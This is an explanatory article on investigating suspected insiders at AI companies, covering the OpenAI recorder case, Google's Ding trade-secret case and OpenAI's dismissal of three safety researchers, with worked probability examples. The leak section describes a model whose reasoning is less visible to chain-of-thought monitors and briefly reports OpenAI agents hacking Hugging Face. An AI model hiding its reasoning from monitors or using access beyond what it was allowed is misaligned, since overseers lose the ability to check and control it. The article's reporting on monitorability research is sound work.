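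The theft of a frontier model would be an enormous loss, but only the part that access controls would not already prevent should count toward justifying a ban at odds of 1 in 435. In the imaginary company, a ban would remove a thousand people, 998 of them probably innocent, and a foreign service could still approach the other 4,000. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, has said that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers are American.

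Coxon's comparison with SpaceX is also flawed because the export rules that restrict access to rocket technology generally treat holders of a green card (permanent US residency) like citizens. The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October with planting a recorder had a green card. Nor can a company simply adopt its own nationality rule, since US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September 2026 is more promising. It would require AI companies that do business with the Pentagon to report how they assess their staff and manage the threats staff might pose.

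The right triage decision is to hold the report for more information, and the easiest way to get some is to ask Coxon. A security team or the FBI could ask him in private who made the jokes, whether anyone ever described a specific incident, and whether he learned of it first-hand. If he remembers, for example, that a colleague once found an unexplained copy of some training code, investigators have a date and a server to check, but if he remembers only the jokes, they have nothing to investigate yet.

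## The OpenAI recording device and the Google file theft

Coxon's claim about Chinese spies included no evidence that investigators could examine. Two other cases began with such evidence, a recorder hidden at OpenAI and uploads in Google's network records. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors accuse a former engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of planting the recorder. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. In the Google case, a jury convicted a former engineer, Linwei Ding, of trade secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the trial judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. In both cases, the evidence that someone took information is much stronger than the evidence that they did so for a foreign government.

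### From the device to a suspect

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and only they and their assistants could book it.

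A hidden microphone in such a room is strong evidence that somebody meant to record conversations there, but at first it was weaker evidence that anyone had succeeded. Citing the FBI's affidavit, Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. OpenAI and the Justice Department described the contents as encrypted, while the affidavit said only that they "may have been".

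The device alone wasn't enough to identify who had planted it. OpenAI called it "sophisticated", but the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that Amazon sold the model for $24. An amateur could easily have bought one, and so could a professional who wanted a device that nobody would trace to a government.

The room had no camera in September. Gioino reports that cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it on ten days that month, including for about four hours on the afternoon of 28 September. This shows he had an opportunity. But he worked for the company, so the value of the footage depends on how many colleagues passed the room as often. Ten appearances would mean very little if his desk was nearby.

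Investigators also looked at his questions to an internal AI tool. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the complaint, dates these questions to between 17 August and 16 September. He allegedly asked where external partners usually met OpenAI staff and what meetings a particular room had that day. Anyone arranging a meeting might ask the same things, so the questions would look more suspicious if he had no meeting to arrange. His calendar could help to show whether he did.

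The chatbot records are more specific. Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used an account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder, and some of the questions matched the device that OpenAI found. Few people would ask these questions by chance, but investigators still have to prove who typed them. They attribute the questions to Alfozan partly because the account shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own. A married couple would normally share an internet address at home, so the addresses barely help to show which of them typed the questions. Comparing the time of each question with where he was would help more. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

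By 5 October the room had a camera, which recorded Alfozan going in and checking behind the television. This is probably the best early evidence about who planted the device, because it suggests he knew something had been there. He might have been looking for a cable, but that wouldn't explain why he was in a room he had no authority to enter. Later that day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar circuit board. Engineers often own such boards, so the second one means little by itself. After collecting the bag the next day, Alfozan sent the company a list of things he said someone had stolen from the bag. The list, as Gioino quotes it, doesn't mention the board.

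An innocent employee could match any one of these items, but few would match all of them. Suppose 2,000 people could have entered an imaginary company's building and one of them planted a recorder. If similar footage would turn up for one innocent person in 20, about 100 innocent people remain under suspicion along with the culprit. If one in 500 of those innocent people would also enter a restricted room and look behind the television, the expected number of innocent matches falls to 0.2, and the chance that a person who matches is the culprit is 1/1.2, or about 83%. If one innocent person in 200 also carries a similar board, that chance rises to 99.9%.

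These figures are invented, and they assume that the items are independent and that the culprit would fit every one. But the calculation shows why finding a device helps so much. Somebody must have planted it, so the investigator can start from one culprit among 2,000 people instead of estimating how rare spies are. The same evidence is almost no help in determining whether the culprit had a principal, because a man working for a foreign state and a man acting alone would look the same on camera.

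### Was there a foreign principal?

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The complaint charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. As National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* pointed out, the complaint did not allege that Saudi Arabia directed him or took part. It also did not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings.

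Officials were less careful. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an alleged "attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and a serious threat to national security. His words suggest a foreign plot, but the public evidence for one at that point was little more than Alfozan's nationality and his plane tickets. Daily Sabah's report of the arrest mentioned Coxon's claim about Chinese spies, which a case against a Saudi engineer doesn't corroborate. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, pointed out that his client was charged under a recording law, not with acting as a foreign agent.

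At a detention hearing on 19 October, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had exchanged frequent messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. This person allegedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and told him that the country needed him more than the US did. He allegedly replied "100", but also said he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI stock had vested.

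The messages suggest he was considering a move home. He had said something similar on a podcast, recalling that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised young Saudis in 2016 to build their skills in America first. The reported messages don't include a request for OpenAI's secrets. A foreign intelligence service would usually want a source to stay at the company, so an attempt to hire him away is slight evidence that he wasn't acting on instructions.

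A law-enforcement official told the Journal that the FBI was considering a different theory, that Alfozan may have taken information to offer to the Saudi government without having been recruited. The official said the FBI might seek an economic espionage charge on that basis, but that the inquiry might lead to no further charges. Pernik said the government had told him nothing about additional charges and that Alfozan would fight the allegations in court.

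Several other facts sounded worse than they were. When he was arrested, Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby, on a flight leaving three days later. But prosecutors said he had booked them in September, so he was probably not reacting to the discovery of the device, and his lawyers said he often bought one-way tickets. After the arrest, his wife and son left on tickets that a member of the Saudi military had bought. The lawyers said the man was the wife's brother-in-law and had not used military funds.

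The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his whole bail, which magistrate judge Alex Tse compared to a blank cheque. The offer was a good reason to worry that he might flee, but it is weak evidence of spying, because Saudi Arabia has helped its citizens with bail in ordinary criminal cases. It did so for a student in Oregon who was charged over a fatal hit-and-run and disappeared before his trial.

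Later filings contained more relevant evidence, which Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* describes in a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. Prosecutors said that Alfozan repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the state's investment fund. He allegedly asked for internal background on a visit by ministry officials on 9 September. Prosecutors also said he was in contact with the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September.

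Alfozan's contact with a Saudi minister is only modest evidence that he was passing on secrets, because he would probably have had such contacts anyway. They would be unusual for most employees, but he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a partner at a Riyadh investment fund, and Alswaha had attended a round table that he hosted. His questions about OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi side are stronger evidence, because his contacts might have wanted that information. But as the host, he might have wanted to know what his guests had discussed with his employer. A Saudi request for that information, or a message passing it on, would be much harder to explain innocently.

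### What changed in November

In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade secret theft, or that Alfozan had worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyers cited this statement when they asked for his release. Prosecutors replied that the lawyers had no basis for assuming the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC.

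On 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings. They alleged he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports further allegations that he made AI transcripts, renamed the recordings by their contents and uploaded some of them to Dropbox. At a hearing the next day, the prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material.

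If prosecutors can prove this, they will fill the two largest gaps in the original complaint by showing that someone recorded conversations and by tying the recordings to Alfozan's own laptop. It would then matter less who typed into his wife's chatbot account. But OpenAI believed the recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so the three weeks of recordings must have involved other equipment or a recorder placed there earlier. Whether Alfozan was present matters because federal law generally lets a person record a conversation he is part of. Prosecutors say the evidence strongly suggests that he did not attend many of these meetings and had no right to.

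The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer and nothing worse. That explains the circuit boards better than the sorted transcripts of other people's meetings. But a jury could reject this explanation without concluding that he was acting for a foreign principal, since employees might also record executives to learn about a share sale or to help a start-up. The Dropbox uploads could be backups or a way of sharing the files, and Dropbox's access records may show whether anyone else opened them.

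Tse released Alfozan on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Tse was deciding whether Alfozan needed to be in jail before the trial, so the ruling doesn't clear Alfozan of the recording charge or prevent prosecutors from adding others. Prosecutors had alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, but Engadget's headline described him as allegedly affiliated with it himself.

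### How Google missed Ding's uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

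Google did not notice the uploads at the time. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google's inquiry started with a smaller upload that Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. A Google investigator asked him about it on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession. He didn't mention the earlier uploads.

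He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of a company called Zhisuan. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first.

The evidence of what was done and who did it was unusually good. Google's records showed the transfers, the files were in Ding's own account, and he had access to them through his job. His explanation was reasonable for one small upload, since people do keep examples of their work, but it was much less convincing for a thousand files, especially after Zhisuan circulated a document about needing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

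Prosecutors alleged that, while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was at work. The badge log alone would have misled investigators, because it records only where the badge was. Investigators need camera footage or a witness to show who was carrying it.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The table compares these offences with the charge against Alfozan.

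| Offence | What prosecutors must prove, in outline | Intended or known benefit to a foreign state? | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal interception | The accused intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to intercept speech that people reasonably expected to be private | No | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The accused knowingly took a trade secret without permission, meant someone other than its owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | No | 10 years |
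| Economic espionage | The accused knowingly took a trade secret without permission | Yes; a state-controlled body or a state's agent also counts | 15 years |

Information is a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. According to press accounts of the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had left the documents open to thousands of employees. The jury rejected that argument, but companies should take it seriously, because loose internal access makes theft easier and may make it harder to prosecute.

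Economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government to order the theft, pay for it or even receive what was stolen. An engineer can commit the offence by stealing a trade secret that he intends to offer to a ministry next year, even if the ministry has never heard of him. But prosecutors must prove what he intended or knew when he took it.

In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Judge Vince Chhabria held that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would be helping it.

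The dates were a serious problem for the prosecution. Around June 2022, early in the uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, which is good evidence that he wanted to help a business and himself. The clearest link to the state came months after the end of the period that Chhabria considered. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that in late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

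Prosecutors could reasonably argue that the application showed what Ding had wanted all along, and the jury apparently accepted that he had meant to help the state. But a founder who only wanted money would also apply for government support once he had a company to fund. The ruling establishes only that the evidence was too weak to convict Ding of intending to help China's government, not that he had no wish to do so.

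An FBI official called the January verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Articles that repeat this are now out of date. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the thefts, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The maximum terms on his original 14 counts added up to 175 years, so the sentence a defendant "faces" is a poor guide to the one he will get. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

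Later in the autumn, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions don't contradict Chhabria's ruling, because officials can impose them without convincing a jury, and a theft can benefit Chinese companies even if prosecutors can't prove that the thief meant to help the state.

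Any espionage charge against Alfozan would meet similar difficulties. Prosecutors would have to prove that the recordings contained trade secrets and that he intended or knew, when he took them, that a foreign state would benefit. His messages from August and September could therefore matter more than anything he planned afterwards. The beneficiary's identity would matter too. Humain probably counts as state-controlled. Prosecutors say that he wrote in October about joining Echelon, an AI start-up founded by a Saudi prince, but a prince's private company isn't automatically part of the government. Engadget reports that Chhabria had already questioned keeping Alfozan in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

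### Collecting evidence without alerting the suspect

Google's conversation with Ding on 8 December 2023 shows the risk of asking questions too soon. He learned from it that Google had noticed an upload, but Google had not yet searched his history and found the far larger ones. Prosecutors say he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before leaving, which must have been after that conversation. An investigator who had checked the history first could have asked about a thousand files instead of a handful and cut off his access the same day.

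A company should therefore preserve evidence before it confronts anyone, including when it investigates a suspected leak. It should stop the automatic deletion of logs, messages and camera footage. If it can't take the suspect's work laptop without the suspect noticing, it should copy the laptop's contents from a backup. Even a fairly weak report can justify these steps.

How long the company normally keeps logs also matters. If Google had kept its network records for only a year, the search on 29 December 2023 would have missed the first seven months of uploads. If it had kept them for only six months, the search would have missed every upload from 2022 and early 2023. Camera systems often overwrite footage within weeks, so investigators should save it on the first day.

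OpenAI was more patient and removed the recorder without announcing the discovery. The camera in the room then captured the visit on 5 October. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that the company restricted Alfozan's access in stages before suspending it, and coordinated his dismissal with the FBI. A gradual restriction can pass for routine maintenance. It also protects the employee if the suspicion is wrong, because his colleagues don't have to hear about it. But it gives a real thief more time, so a company should first cut off access to whatever would be most damaging to lose, such as model weights, and move sensitive meetings to another room.

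Every item needs a chain of custody, which is a written history of who found it, who has held it and what they did to it. For a memory card, a specialist should make an exact copy, calculate a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data changes) for both the card and the copy, and examine only the copy. If the fingerprints match, the other side can't easily claim that someone altered the files. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to analyse the device and identify the employee. An investigator can use a model's answer as a lead, but should save the question and the output and then find the underlying record, since a court will want to see that record.

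The search of Alfozan's bag shows why such notes matter. Security staff opened the bag and removed a circuit board, and he later reported that cash, a credit card and other belongings had been stolen. Nobody has shown that the staff took them. But if there are no photographs, no inventory and no second person in the room, a defence lawyer can ask what else happened to the bag and whether the board was ever in it.

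The company should call the police once it has good evidence of a crime and needs evidence from somewhere it has no right to search. OpenAI alerted the FBI shortly after finding the recorder. The most important evidence since then has come from Alfozan's personal laptop, which an employer generally can't search without consent but police can search with a warrant. A suspect's imminent departure is another reason to call quickly. According to the indictment, FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

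Once the police are involved, the company should ask a lawyer before searching anything else. American courts can treat a search by a private company as a government search if officers requested or encouraged it, and may exclude the evidence if the officers would have needed a warrant. OpenAI's staff opened the bag after the company had alerted the FBI, so Alfozan's lawyers may ask whether the FBI requested or encouraged the search.

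A company can also report an act without naming a suspect. OpenAI could have given the FBI the recorder on 30 September even without knowing who had planted it. If the only evidence is one employee's suspicion of a colleague, the company should usually check its own records first, because it can't easily withdraw a name once the FBI has it.

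## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over suspected leaks

When a company's secret appears in the press, the company can be fairly sure that somebody leaked it, but it may have no device to trace or record of a transfer. OpenAI was in this position in September 2026, after the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI opened an internal inquiry and on 1 October dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny sharing company secrets, and Korbak and Balesni say they believe the real reason for their dismissal was their safety work. No court has ruled on either account.

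### From the article to the dismissals

The article was about how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Since late 2024, OpenAI's models have worked through hard problems on a written scratchpad called a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra passes information from a later layer of its network back to an earlier one, so it reuses some layers before writing each word or part of a word. OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its documentation for Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's reporting "confused" and said the change was modest.

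In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on keeping chains of thought readable, and Wang was a co-author. In it, they asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, according to The Next Web (2026).

The fullest account of what happened next is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen staff, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal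 with Greenblatt.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The Information published its article on 1 September, and within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The company's security investigators called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week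 later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason, and they say it put nothing in writing. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni says it told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.

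Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it after she asked it to nearly a year ago. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

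On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve monitorability and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post by thezvi, also quotes their request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with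 outside organisations.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it replied to the letter in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to preserving monitorability, and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it later referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

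OpenAI has not published the inquiry's findings, or said which rules the researchers allegedly broke or what information they allegedly mishandled. When TechCrunch asked which policies were involved, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. The researchers have not published their Signal messages, some of which presumably no longer exist, or the authorisation that Balesni says he had. They may have lost access to that authorisation along with their work accounts. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence, and it can hardly describe a leaked design in detail without disclosing more of it.

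Three claims are easy to confuse: that the researchers were the article's source, that they shared information outside approved procedures, and that OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy. Each could be true without the others. For example, a researcher might break a rule by discussing work on Signal, have nothing to do with the article, and be dismissed when a colleague who hadn't raised safety concerns would have received a warning.

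### Whether they were the article's source

OpenAI's public statements don't accuse the three of being The Information's source. According to Balesni, the investigators' theory is that someone at OpenAI told Greenblatt a secret and that Greenblatt told the reporters. All three researchers deny the first part, and Greenblatt denies the second. The denials are weak evidence, because a guilty person would probably deny it too, but OpenAI has published no evidence for either part.

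A leak inquiry often starts with access logs, which record whose account opened a document and when. Suppose 200 people at an imaginary company opened a document and one of them leaked it. Based on access alone, each has a 0.5% chance of being the leaker. If the leaker must be one of 10 who know a certain outsider, each of those 10 has a 10% chance. That justifies some questions but is far from a finding of guilt, since each is nine times as likely to be innocent as guilty. If the company dismissed three of the 10, there would be a 70% chance that the leaker still worked there.

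Even the 10% figure holds only if the leaker is one of the ten. If investigators are only half sure of that, each person's chance of being the leaker falls to 5%. The logs also don't show who heard about the design in a meeting or read it over a colleague's shoulder. In OpenAI's case, the Journal reports that people at AI companies were discussing efforts to build more opaque models that summer, so some people who knew about such work may never have opened a particular file.

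Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Suppose 90% of leakers in this position would use them, and 60% of innocent employees would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 10% chance that an employee leaked to about 14%. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI's training warns staff about spies, so the 60% may be too low. Deleting messages also removes evidence that might have cleared an innocent employee.

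The text of the article may be more useful than the logs. If it repeats an error or odd phrase from only one version of a document, the investigator can focus on people who saw that version. Some companies give each reader slightly different wording for this reason. If The Information's reporting was as confused as Pachocki said, its source may have known about the design only second-hand, or the reporters may have introduced the confusion themselves.

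Investigators also need to check when each message was sent. By 9 September, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" were public enough for Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to use them in questions to OpenAI. An employee who used them on Signal a week later did not necessarily reveal anything. If he had used them in July, investigators would have much more reason to ask how the other person knew about them.

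### Whether they broke the rules

Korbak acknowledges using Signal, and OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, so it is reasonable to accept that he used an unapproved channel. This doesn't establish that he told Greenblatt anything METR wasn't entitled to know. OpenAI also said that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. A headline saying that it fired all three over Signal chats is therefore an overstatement, especially for Wang, who says the email was the only reason OpenAI gave her.

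The researchers' phrase "working norms" doesn't rule out a breach of written policy. People on an urgent project often ignore a rule that nobody enforces. If managers knew that staff were using Signal with METR and didn't object, a company could fairly tell the staff to stop but would have a poor case for dismissing one of them without warning.

Why someone shares information and who receives it matter more than people tend to assume, and what they share matters less. This applies, for example, when an engineer sends one page about a model's design to someone outside the company.

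| | Example | What makes it different | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | He sends it to a rival that has offered him a job | He takes the information for his own or someone else's gain | Dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prosecution |
| Breach of confidentiality | He sends it to a friend at a nonprofit for comments | He breaks a promise in his contract or a company policy, even if he means well | A warning, dismissal or a lawsuit |
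| Protected disclosure | He sends it to a regulator as evidence that the company hid a danger | He reports a kind of wrongdoing or danger that the law covers, to a recipient it recognises | The employer may not lawfully punish him for it |

These categories overlap, since a protected disclosure may also break the engineer's contract. Whistleblower statutes determine when the law protects him anyway. Telling an organisation about a danger isn't a protected disclosure just because the organisation works on safety.

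OpenAI's public statements don't accuse the three researchers of theft. If OpenAI authorised their conversations, as the three say, they were ordinary work and belong in none of the rows. An inquiry therefore shouldn't simply ask who has been talking to outsiders. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, so that question would flag him however careful he had been.

### Whether safety advocacy was the real reason

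A leak inquiry would probably have included all three researchers even if nobody at OpenAI resented their push for outside oversight and readable chains of thought, although that shared advocacy makes their dismissal on the same afternoon look suspicious. The leak concerned monitorability, and the suspected leaker was a safety researcher, so the investigators were bound to look at colleagues who discussed monitorability with safety researchers.

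The differing reasons are also weak evidence of a pretext, since the three researchers may have done different things. The lack of any written explanation is more troubling, because an employer with a strong case can usually give the employee the details in confidence. But American lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible, so an honest company might have done the same.

OpenAI's tolerance of earlier criticism is evidence in its favour. The Standard reports that on 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the researchers' letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety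 efforts*, and OpenAI did not dismiss them en masse. But a company could tolerate posts on X and still object to employees who help outsiders examine its models. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence because, as thezvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere.

The best test would be to see how OpenAI treated other employees, some of whom its investigators also questioned. If others had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, and the main difference was that they hadn't argued for more oversight, the researchers' account would become much more likely. OpenAI's account would become much more likely if it had dismissed people for similar breaches even though they had never criticised it. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it doesn't see these as good-faith mistakes,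 a serious thing to imply about named people without giving details.

The investigators might also have acted honestly but reached the wrong conclusion. Balesni has since said that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him, because of his security memo to the board. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account and cautions that it is only his side of the story. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns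 he raised had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner identified the document he had shared, so the argument was over whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal. In the 2026 case, the public doesn't know of any document that OpenAI objects to. Some former employees see a pattern in the dismissals, but one contested case is weak evidence about another. The press is also much more likely to cover the dismissal of a well-known safety researcher than that of an engineer who leaked a product plan.

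### Running a fair inquiry

A company that suspects a leak is entitled to investigate, sometimes quickly, but before questioning anyone it should write down the scope of the inquiry, including the question, the period and the records involved. In OpenAI's case, the question might have been who disclosed the details in the article of 1 September, which would make messages sent after that date mostly irrelevant. If investigators find something else, such as a wrongly opened email, they should pass it to a separate process. Otherwise a search for one leaker can become a search for any fault in people already under suspicion, as happened to some academics under the China Initiative.

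The investigators should come from outside the team concerned. OpenAI used its security investigations team, which appears to meet this condition, but it isn't public who made the final decision. Before the dismissals, people at OpenAI had disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak thought METR would get too little access, while a senior executive wanted to keep it from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Nobody who took part in that disagreement should decide whether their opponents keep their jobs.

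Searches of personal phones need stricter limits than searches of work laptops. A phone may hold messages to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator, and an employee who fears for her job can't freely refuse to unlock it. The company could ask to see only her chats with one named person between two dates, let her bring an adviser, and record everything the investigators looked at. They should not treat a refusal as proof of guilt, since innocent people also value their privacy. Disappearing messages are a fair reason to ask early, but the company can start by asking her to turn off automatic deletion, without anyone reading the messages yet.

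The employee then needs a written allegation specific enough to answer. Korbak can't show that a message was harmless or authorised if he doesn't know which message OpenAI means. OpenAI could check several of the disputed facts in its own records, such as whether someone authorised Balesni's contact with Greenblatt, when Wang asked IT to remove her access, and how soon she told the executive about the email. A company can give the accused the details of an allegation without making them public, since people accused of a leak presumably already know the information they are said to have leaked.

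Someone who had no part in the inquiry should review the result. An outside lawyer or a retired judge could read the file, hear from both sides and, if the researchers agreed, publish short answers on whether they broke a written rule and whether OpenAI treated others who broke it the same way. This would reveal nothing about Astra's design. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) complains that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and an outside review would partly address that. The reviewer should not report to the managers who made the decision. In a 2024 letter, Senator Schatz's office had already asked OpenAI who its whistleblower channels report to, and whether it follows the non-retaliation practices it requires of its suppliers.

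Clear rules about outside contacts would prevent some of these disputes. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. The agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The assessors can't use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. All three dismissed researchers have objected to these terms. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. New rules may not reassure them while they still don't know what the three were dismissed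 for.

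## Accusations of copied models: Huawei's Pangu and distillation

Outsiders can't check whether the three researchers leaked anything, because OpenAI holds the evidence and hasn't published it. Accusations that one developer copied another's model are sometimes much easier to check, because anyone can compare the models if both developers have released their weights. Both sets of weights were public in July 2025, when a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but most of the evidence for that is in private logs.

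### What HonestAGI measured

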